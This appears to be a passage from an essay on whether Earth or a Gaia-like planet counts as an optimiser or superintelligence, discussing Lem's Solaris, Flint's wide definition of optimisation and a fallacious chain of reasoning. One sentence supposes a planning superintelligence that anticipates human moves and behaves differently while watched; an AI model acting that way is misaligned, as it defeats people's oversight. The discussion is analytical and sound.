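Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022), in *Gaia as Solaris*, try to imagine the strongest physically possible Gaia, a conscious superorganism that can act intentionally. Their model is Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel *Solaris*, about a planet that orbits two suns and is almost entirely covered by one ocean. The ocean stabilises the planet's orbit, which would otherwise be unstable. When human scientists bombard the ocean with X-rays, it confronts them with physical copies of people from their most painful memories.

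This planet would pass more of the tests than the Earth does. It keeps its orbit near a target, and it responds to an unfamiliar intervention differently depending on whom it is dealing with. It's hard to see how it could do this without some kind of internal search. It also controls elementary particles in ways far beyond human physics.

Even so, the scientists in the novel can't establish whether the ocean's behaviour consists of actions at all. They don't know what it wants, so they can't tell whether the copies are a success, a mistake or something else, or whether the ocean is efficient. Its control over matter is also no evidence that it would outperform humans at, say, persuasion or mathematics. A planet could therefore be much more impressive than Earth and still be hard to classify.

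Janković and colleagues suggest that such a planet might evolve if its organisms became closely dependent on one another very early. They estimate that on Earth, once-independent microbes took at least 1.6 billion years to become parts of complex cells. Earlier mergers, or first habitats that were close together and connected, might lead to a more tightly integrated biosphere. They speculate that such a biosphere would also suppress disruptive species such as ours.

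The main objection is again that selection would favour cheaters. Janković and colleagues reply that biospheres without cheaters would be better at avoiding extinction, and that cheating might be possible only for a limited time. These replies make a living ocean conceivable but not likely, because extinction would remove the cooperators along with the cheaters. Janković and colleagues admit that one could see the whole scenario as wild speculation.

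### Wide and narrow definitions

Flint wants a wide definition because some systems can reshape the world without being agents. He points out that people can push the world into a basin of attraction, after which it will continue towards the target without them. The outcome is the same if someone starts such a process by accident. The microbes that put oxygen into the air transformed the planet without intending to, and a definition limited to planners would exclude them.

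Moynihan's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes a fictional version of this danger, from a 1912 novel by Gaston de Pawlowski. In the novel, a planetary being grows gradually out of trade and machinery and comes to rule over humans. It is completely unconscious, so anyone watching only for a conscious rival would notice it too late.

A narrow definition is useful for a different reason: it lets us draw conclusions about strategy. If a planning superintelligence opposed us, we should expect it to anticipate our moves, look for ways around obstacles and perhaps behave differently while we were watching. We shouldn't expect any of this from the Earth. If people cooled the planet with reflective particles for hundreds of thousands of years, the weathering feedback would tend to warm it again by letting carbon dioxide build up. In a sense the Earth would be resisting us,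 but we could calculate how in advance, and it wouldn't search for another way to warm up if we also removed the extra carbon dioxide.

The reviewer of *The ground of optimization* who wanted the definition to include learning gave an even more extreme example. If physicists accidentally created a bubble of a more stable vacuum, it would expand and destroy everything in its path, so we could say that it optimises for expansion. The bubble would be a catastrophe, but there would be no point in thinking about how to outwit it.

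Both definitions are useful, provided that nobody moves from one to the other halfway through an argument. For example, someone might reason like this:

1. The Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years despite many disturbances.
2. The Earth is therefore a powerful optimiser.
3. No human organisation could have done the same.
4. The Earth is therefore a superintelligence.

The evidence for regulation gives some support to the second step, at least in Flint's sense of "optimiser", though "powerful" still depends on the baseline. The third step is true, but it is about size and endurance. The fourth step doesn't follow, because it requires the Earth to outperform us in nearly all *cognitive* fields. The earlier steps cover only one achievement and give no reason to think it required cognition.

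The free energy account can lead to a similar mistake, because it moves from stability to inference, then to beliefs, and then to agency. Rubin and colleagues claim only "an elementary form of agency" and define their terms, but a reader who gives "belief" and "agency" their everyday meanings could easily conclude that the planet holds opinions as a person does.
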